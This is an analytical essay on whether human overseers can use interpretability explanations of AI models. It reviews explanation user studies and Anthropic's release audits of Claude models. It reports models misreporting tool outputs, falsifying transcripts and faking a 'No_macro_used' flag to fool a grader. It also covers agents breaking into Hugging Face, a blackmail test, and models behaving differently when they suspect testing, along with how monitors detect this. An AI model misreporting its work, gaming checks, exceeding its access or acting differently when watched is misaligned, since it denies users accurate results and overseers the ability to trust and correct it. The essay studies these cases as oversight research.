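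The evidence for this is weak. The average novice missed less than half a question out of nine, so experts had almost no room to do better. With only 18 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The study also reports no comparison with students who saw the graphs without the text, so it can't show how much the text helped. Students often relied on the facilitator for context, whereas an overseer reading a written summary may have nobody to ask.

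The questions also tested only whether students understood the display. A student could answer them all correctly without being able to predict what the model would do on a new prompt, or whether it would still answer "Paris" if someone removed the features for country names.

### What ELIA counts as verified

ELIA also checks the text it shows. Qwen first extracts the factual claims from its own explanation. Software compares numbers and labels with the data behind the graph, and Qwen judges whether the more general claims are plausible. Nearly all the claims about circuits passed:

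| Subject of the text | Claims marked as verified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole circuit | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
| Part of the circuit | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
| Single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

Some of the claims that passed could have passed for almost any prompt. In the France example, the text called the late layers a "decision-making hub", and Qwen accepted this because it fits a general principle that late layers combine information. Qwen gave the same reason for accepting that high activity suggests the model is confident in its answer. An overseer might take this second claim as evidence that the answer is reliable, although the check didn't use the probability the model gave to "Paris".

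Claims about features have a different problem, which is that they pass if they match a feature's label, even if the label is wrong. For example, the statement that a feature in layer 10 concerns "country-related terms" passed because the graph contains a feature in that layer with a matching label. Qwen also wrote that label, based on the tokens that activate the feature most.

Eidt and Feldhus recognise the risk of using the same model to write and check the text, and they limit it with fixed rules and direct comparisons with the data. These safeguards work better for numbers than for general claims. Eidt and Feldhus also found that ablating the main features and paths changed the output of the model being explained far more than ablating random ones. This is good evidence that the graph includes important parts of that model, but it doesn't test whether the sentences describe those parts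 correctly.

A more useful experiment would give a summary to one group but not another, then ask both to predict what happens when someone changes the model. The closest experiments used simpler systems, or language models' explanations of their own answers. None used descriptions of circuits or had people decide whether to release or restrict a real AI system. Most are also several years old. They measure what people can do with an explanation, but they are indirect evidence about overseers.

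### The truth and the whole truth

An explanation can fail by including something false or by leaving something out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied these faults separately in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* They call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to songs chosen by a music recommender. The recommender picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, which used features such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees. The least sound explanations replaced the trees with a rule about a single feature, which only approximated their decisions. The most complete explanations included an overview of the whole process,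 the recommender's confidence in each song, and more of the listeners with similar tastes.

The researchers scored each participant's understanding by counting correct statements about the recommender and subtracting incorrect ones:

| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the least trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
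| High | Low | Among the worst scores |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best because it seemed to balance detail and simplicity. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. With only four or five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed how the versions ranked, so their conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis but not a firm result.

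If this is right, it counts against the usual summary of the GPT-2 name circuit. "It copies the name that is not repeated" is fairly sound but very incomplete, like the explanations in the last row. The comparison is imperfect because people in that group also had to make sense of complicated trees, which may have added to their difficulty.

Participants also couldn't tell whether their explanation lacked soundness or completeness. When they rated the two separately on a 21-point scale, the ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. One group received explanations high in soundness and low in completeness, and another received the reverse, but both rated theirs as slightly more sound than complete. An overseer probably can't judge from a summary alone how much its writer left out.

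People also guess at what an explanation leaves out. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. After reading a full list of its inputs several times, one participant still asked whether it used lyrics. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose pairing explanations to prevent this kind of unsupported inference. For the name circuit, a second sentence could state that other heads take over if someone removes the main ones.

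### Predicting a model's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations make models more simulatable. They used one model that classified movie reviews and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course.

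In one test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers balanced the examples so that students couldn't do well by giving the right answer instead of predicting the model's output.

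They compared four methods and a combination. LIME lists important features with weights, and Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to produce the same output. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows edits that would change the output. The first row below gives accuracy without explanations, and the others give the change in percentage points:

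| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways. Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on income records and prototypes on altered inputs, are statistically significant. About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. But most estimates are uncertain by eight points or more in either direction, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

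One of the failures involved the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model classified it as negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of the students' 13 predictions for this example were correct after they saw the explanations.

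Anchor's rule covers what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so a reader can't use it to predict what happens when the word is absent. Similarly, a reader couldn't use "A causes the output" to predict what happens without A in the toy network with a hidden second path. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations need to distinguish sufficient causes from necessary ones.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions. For movie reviews, accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating was 5 out of 7 instead of 4, so the ratings may not have been related to accuracy at all. The programmers' ratings of code summaries were similarly poor indicators of understanding.

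*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports mixed results from earlier studies. In one, highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about images. In another, some kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's output from the explanation alone.

### When a language model explains its own answer

Language models' explanations of their own answers look more like the sentences an overseer reads. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The measure is:

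simulation precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ questions for which the explanation supports a prediction

If the model does output that penguins can fly, the explanation counts as precise even though it is false about birds, because the measure concerns what the reader learns about the model.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork, which is sensible and factually correct. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said it wasn't.

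On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made little difference. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. The score also leaves out questions for which the explanation supports no prediction, which made up about 41% of the related questions in the study's mixed set.

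People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had a correlation of about 0.01 with its precision. Disagreement between raters doesn't explain this, because their ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with one another. Precision also reflected real differences between explanations, falling from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it hadn't chosen. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to help them predict its behaviour.

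A high precision score doesn't show that the explanation helped, because someone who knows the original question and answer can often guess the answer to a related question without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If predictors were right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation would have added five percentage points. The same method would work for a circuit summary. Overseers could see a component's name and a few examples, predict the effect of removing the component, and then predict again after reading the summary.

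### Spotting a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found in four experiments with 3,800 people that those who can predict a model don't always notice when it is wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount, while others saw the predictions but not the formula. Other versions of the model used eight features instead of two.

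All versions of the model gave the same predictions for the apartments in these comparisons, so any differences came from how the researchers presented it. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Their answers were less accurate as a result, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

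The researchers then showed participants a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, making it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, where people who saw the formula made smaller corrections. But when a message warned them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, seeing the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

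This result is striking because the formula was sound and complete, and few summaries of a neural network could be as accurate. It contained the information needed to find the mistake. The researchers, who were looking for errors, used it to choose the unusual apartments, but it did not help people who were estimating prices.

Overseers may be more motivated than online participants who earned a few dollars, and they may know more about models. But a writer can also help them by spelling out what an explanation implies. A careful reader could work out from "It averages the open brackets" that a model will have trouble with long nested lists. Adding "so it can mistake long nested lists for flat ones" makes the likely error clear to everyone else.

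### Deciding whether to trust a model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked people to make a decision much like an overseer's. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The model used race and gender, which all the law students they surveyed wanted to exclude. It ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, the two features the students most wanted to include.

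The researchers then wrote three explanations in the form of short rules. Each had high fidelity, meaning that its rules nearly always gave the same output as the model. In the main study, 41 law students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What participants saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
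|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The students' comments suggest that they decided mainly by whether the rules mentioned race and gender. This was a sensible way to judge the explanation they were given, but two of the explanations left out the facts the students needed. All the students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but it did not prevent the problem.

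An explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two features always have the same value. The model classifies a case as positive if the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation applies the same rule to the first feature, so their outputs match on every case. But if someone changes only the second feature from 1 to −1, the model's output changes, while a reader relying on the explanation would expect it to stay the same.

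In real data, other features can carry information about race, so rules that don't mention race can closely match a model that uses it. Lakkaraju and Bastani searched for rules that would mislead people, but an honest writer could mislead them by accident by choosing the shortest rules that match the model's outputs. Circuits pose a similar risk because two accounts of a circuit can give the same answers through different steps. An overseer who wants to know whether a model uses race needs to see what the model does when only race changes.

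Being able to ask questions may help. In a follow-up, six other law students could explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. This is weak evidence, because with six people the true rate of trust could be anywhere from almost zero to about 64%.

### Longer explanations and more confidence

Length can affect trust even when the extra words don't help a reader judge an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. Participants had to rely on the text because they couldn't reliably answer most of the questions themselves.

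The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, measured by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

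In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the text and how sure it sounded. People were more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." But the extra text didn't make them better at spotting wrong answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The study didn't vary fluency, so it can't show whether well-written text has the same effect.

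People did respond to expressions of doubt, which suggests a simple remedy of matching the wording to the model's confidence. The researchers reanalyzed the existing responses in which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. People's estimates for these responses were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't run a new experiment with matched wording. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

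In a circuit summary, matching the wording to the evidence would mean using "causes" only for claims tested by intervention and "may cause" for claims based on activity alone. If every sentence in a long account of a circuit sounded equally certain, an overseer would have no way to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

### When people check an explanation

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had generally found that explanations had no effect on over-reliance or made it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that those experiments used explanations that took too much effort to check. For example, people in one experiment guessed the calories in a photo of a meal, and the explanation for the AI's estimate was a list of calories for each ingredient.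 Checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the calories yourself, so people might as well accept the answer or ignore the AI.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only with the harder mazes, because checking an explanation was then much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

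This is consistent with the price experiments, where the formula was easy to understand but didn't draw anyone's attention to the odd apartment. A short explanation can still be hard to check. A person can check a route through a maze by looking at it, but has to run experiments on GPT-2 to check "It copies the name that is not repeated". Most overseers don't have the time or skills to do that. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, many would accept the sentence without checking it, although the high stakes of a release decision might persuade some to have it checked.

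A writer could make a claim easier to check by including an experimental result with it. An overseer who read that removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 5% would see that removing them is a poor way to stop the behaviour. The result takes a few seconds to read, and the overseer couldn't have run the experiment.

Adding every such result to the summary could overwhelm readers, as the main circuit graph in ELIA often did. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include* tested letting people open further details when they wanted them. These people took in much more information than people who saw only a summary, but reported a similar mental load. People who got all the details at once didn't give consistently better critiques than people with a summary. Participants found summaries more comfortable to use, but the researchers warn that an easy-to-use explanation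 can still be inadequate. Overseers might likewise prefer a one-sentence account of a circuit to a longer one that includes the results they need.

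## The ignored tool result: a circuit finding in a release audit

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, is closer to the situation an overseer faces than the experiments with readers were. The company published both a circuit finding and the one-sentence version most readers would see. The finding concerns a model that ran a tool and then told the user a different number from the one the tool returned.

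### A tool that returned the wrong number

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which is more than 200 pages long, reports that in automated tests the model sometimes claimed a tool had returned the expected result when it had returned a wrong or surprising one. In the example the auditors studied, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

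Features related to bugs and deception were active during the episode, so the auditors investigated whether the model intended to deceive. Their attribution graph showed two competing influences on the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result and favoured 492. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the user's question, before the model had called the tool, and favoured 491. The model had computed an answer while processing the question, and it attended to that answer more strongly than to the tool's.

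The auditors also generated written descriptions of the model's activity with an early natural language autoencoder. The card calls it an "activation oracle", although it wrote open-ended descriptions rather than answering questions. Just after "491", one description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that references to deception appeared at the misreported number but not at the words before it. They interpret this as the model registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

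Finally, the auditors had the model continue the conversation as the user. It produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which Anthropic treats as a sign that the model recognised its report as false. This is weak evidence, because users also question correct answers, and the card gives no comparison with honest reports.

### How strong the evidence is

The graph shows where 491 came from, but it doesn't rule out deception. A model that was going to hide the tool's result would also need to get the right answer from somewhere, most obviously from its own earlier calculation. The graph also doesn't show why the earlier answer received more attention.

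The timing is better evidence for the innocent explanation. A language model computes its activity at a word only after that word is in the text, so activity at "491" can't have caused the model to choose "491". If deception-related activity begins there, the false report caused it.

But this argument holds only if the descriptions mention deception whenever the activity contains it, and they can omit things. In a different test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the neighbouring words didn't mention the suspicion. An intention to deceive could likewise have been present earlier without appearing in any description.

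The descriptions are also inaccurate in places. According to one, the assistant was trying to give "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 is the right answer to the problem and wrong only as a report of what the tool returned. Since these descriptions are more reliable about themes than details, they support little beyond the claim that the activity has something to do with deception.

Neither write-up of the case describes an intervention on the two features, so the causal claim relies on the graph's estimates. If the account is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make the model more likely to report 492.

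### Two sentences and two decisions

A writer could turn this evidence into several sentences, each pointing an overseer towards a different response:

| Sentence | Main evidence | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| "It trusts its own earlier answer." | The graph | Treat it as a reliability problem, and have software check reports against the tool's log |
| "It deceives users about tool results." | The false report and the descriptions | Treat it as an honesty problem, look for other deception and perhaps delay the release |
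| "It reports its own answer as the tool's, and deception-related activity follows." | Both | Fix the reporting, and check whether training on such episodes encourages deception elsewhere |

The top sentence is closest to the graph, but "trusts" suggests that the model judged one source to be better, and the graph shows only which source had more influence. The sentence also leaves out the harm to the user, who received a false statement. The number happened to be correct here, but suppose a tool runs 50 tests on a program and one fails, when the model expected them all to pass. If the model reports 50 passes, the user may release a broken program, whatever caused the false report.

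The second sentence describes the behaviour fairly but suggests a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. An overseer who believed it might spend weeks looking for hidden goals when changing how the model handles tools would have been enough.

The two sentences also lead to different predictions. If the misreporting comes from an answer the model had already worked out, it should be most common on questions the model can solve without the tool and rare on questions it can't, such as how many files a folder contains. If the model misreported those results just as often, the graph would explain only some of the cases.

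### What reached the summary

In the detailed case study, Anthropic calls the account drawn from the graph "a more benign explanation" and concludes that the model later "recognizes the discrepancy and interprets its behavior as misleading and even deceptive". About 30 pages earlier, in a list of key findings, Anthropic covers what appears to be the same behaviour in one sentence. It reports that the model sometimes shows "locally deceptive behavior" on difficult tasks, such as "falsifying the results of tools that fail or produce unexpected responses".

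| Kind of detail | Case study | Key findings |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts act | Features for "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" | No |
| Direction of the effect | One favours 491 and the other 492 | No |
| Size of the effect | One outcompetes the other, with no figures | No |
| Inputs on which it holds | One traced example, with an important condition missing | Difficult tasks with failing or surprising tools |
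| Backups | No | No |
| Test by intervention | No | No |

The later paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives the missing condition. The model was told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but was instructed to report results accurately. An overseer would want to know this, because a user who can't see the output can't catch the false report. The condition also leaves open whether the model behaves the same way when the output is visible.

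The shorter version omits the benign mechanism but keeps the word "deceptive", so a summary can make a finding sound less safe. Anthropic's choice is defensible because the reports were false and the sentence describes a broader pattern than the traced example. But someone who read only the key findings wouldn't know that researchers had found a specific cause for one case.

Neither version gives a frequency. The closest figures are for a related fault, misrepresenting how much of a task the model has completed, and they conflict. Opus 4.6 did this more often than its predecessor in conversations that users had rated or classifiers had flagged. It did this less often when researchers had both models redo conversations in which older models had shown the fault.

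Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety standard the model required. In its account of that decision, the company mentions a report on dangerous capabilities and an internal critique of the report, but doesn't say whether either of them saw the graph. The card's abstract doesn't mention tool results. It names other misaligned behaviours that had increased and says that none of them affected the release assessment.

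The auditors also gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, access to most of the internal reports, including the interpretability results, and asked for an overall judgement of the new model. Its published paragraph doesn't mention tool results either, though it does mention that the new model preferentially deleted files about AI termination, and that interpretability analysis "suggests" the model may have believed the files were fake. Anthropic found the summary "largely fair" but doesn't consider Claude a trustworthy independent authority on such questions.

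### A description that led to faulty training data

The audit's language-switching case had a better outcome because the descriptions pointed to something people could inspect. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a late-night message from someone drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

Signs of Russian appeared before the word "vodka", which seems the obvious cue. A description at the earlier word "next" included the claim that "the text opens with Russian", and a feature for Russia became active at the same word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The descriptions in each conversation mentioned the eventual language long before the model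 used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

The description "The text opens with Russian" is false, since the text is in English. Another description, that the message was "likely translated from Russian", was more useful because it was close to the actual cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that the cause was training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. Removing those examples and checking that the language switching stopped would be an even stronger test.

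The system card includes the descriptions but not the faulty data. A reader in February 2026 would have learned that the model guessed the user's native language, and might have suggested instructing it not to guess. The explanation published in May pointed instead to repairing the data.

Training records also helped explain what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. The records showed that training had mistakenly rewarded 48. As with the ignored tool, the model gave an answer that was already present when it read the question, but this time the answer was wrong. In the key findings, Anthropic writes that the model "decided to output another" answer and leaves out the faulty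 reward, which makes a training error sound like the model's choice.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Auditors can't look up whether a model believed it was being tested. They can count how often it mentions the possibility, but this may be misleading. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 was better at identifying which of two conversations was a test, answering correctly 80% of the time compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

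Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs of awareness in descriptions of the model's activity. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. These are some of the results, including figures from Anthropic's public summary:

| Source of the transcripts | Counted as aware |
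|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations with ordinary users | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never mentioned being evaluated, so the descriptions seem to add information. Both coding sessions were about designing evaluations, which shows how a conversation's topic can produce a false alarm.

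The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each description had a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, independently of the others, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate for ordinary users suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that in everyday conversations, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test.

It is also unclear what counts as awareness. The researchers give "Consistent with swebench task format" as an example of an aware description, but a model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it.

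The measure does respond to interventions in the expected direction. The auditors calculated a direction in the model's activity from two prompts:

testing direction = activity on "an AI undergoing testing" − activity on "an AI having a conversation"

Adding this direction raised the share of aware transcripts on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparisons but isn't calibrated. A result of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

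The same method gave different impressions in two reports. The system card reports "very high rates" of unspoken awareness of being tested in the blackmail test, where the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In the May paper, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's own writing did, and the researchers think the descriptions underestimated it. Both results could be true if the model very often wrote that it was being tested. The researchers may also have used a stricter definition of awareness by May.

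### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The most important question for a release decision is whether the model would behave worse if it didn't suspect a test. The auditors subtracted the testing direction while Opus 4.6 went through automated behavioural tests. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. It cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and sycophancy stayed near zero in separate tests.

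Subtracting random directions, or any of three other directions related to testing or fiction, had much smaller effects, so the result depends on one particular way of representing a test. Anthropic suggests that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest, or that suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect users outside tests.

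When auditors earlier compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's features at different stages of training, they found what Anthropic calls a "dramatic increase" in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. They found no particularly concerning pattern when they made the same comparison for Opus 4.6. Even with the testing direction subtracted, Opus 4.6 showed less misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5.

In the key findings for Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that the model's explicit reasoning about being tested has a "moderate effect", mainly on cooperation with misuse. The summary preserves the effect's sign, its rough size and the behaviour involved. It omits the high rates of unspoken awareness, the reliance on one direction and the more reassuring interpretation. It also attributes the effect to explicit reasoning, although the experiment changed the model's internal activity and reduced both spoken and unspoken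 awareness.

Anthropic judged that it could still learn about important alignment problems despite the model's evaluation awareness. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much verbalized awareness in early versions that it declined to give a formal assessment, and it asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence either way.

### How later reports word such findings

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The descriptions portrayed this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "suggest" this reasoning, whereas Anthropic's public summary states that they "revealed" the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The script proves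 that the variable's value was inaccurate, but only the descriptions support the claim about motive, which the public summary words more strongly.

The public summary also says that the descriptions "indicate" awareness on 26% of SWE-bench problems. It warns that descriptions can be wrong, but not that the percentage is uncalibrated. An overseer could easily read 26% as the share of problems on which the model believed it was being tested.

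Findings about behaviour seem to have affected overall risk judgements more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The executive summary attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 again covers white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He tentatively agrees with the card's "low" rating for misalignment risk, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then assigns its risk categories largely by "vibes". If he is right, there may be no defined process for using even a precise circuit finding in a decision.

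It is less clear whether other laboratories use circuit findings in release decisions. OpenAI has published results on how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra, but the results Anthropic cites concern the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly.

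Two reports on the same incident suggest that interpretability can be absent when investigators need it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched OpenAI's report and one by the evaluator METR for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" without finding any of them. METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, they found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcript. A word search can't prove that nobody examined the model's internal activity, and these are incident reports, not release reports. But a reader of either report would have to rely mostly on what the agents wrote and did.

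### From release audits to monitors

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. It adds that many techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

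In May 2026, Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. In December, Lindsey wrote that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activity directly. The ignored tool result shows how an imperfect monitor could help. If the monitor flagged deception at "491", software could hold the reply and check the tool's log, which would show 492 even if the monitor was wrong about the motive. The log would still need checking if the monitor flagged nothing.
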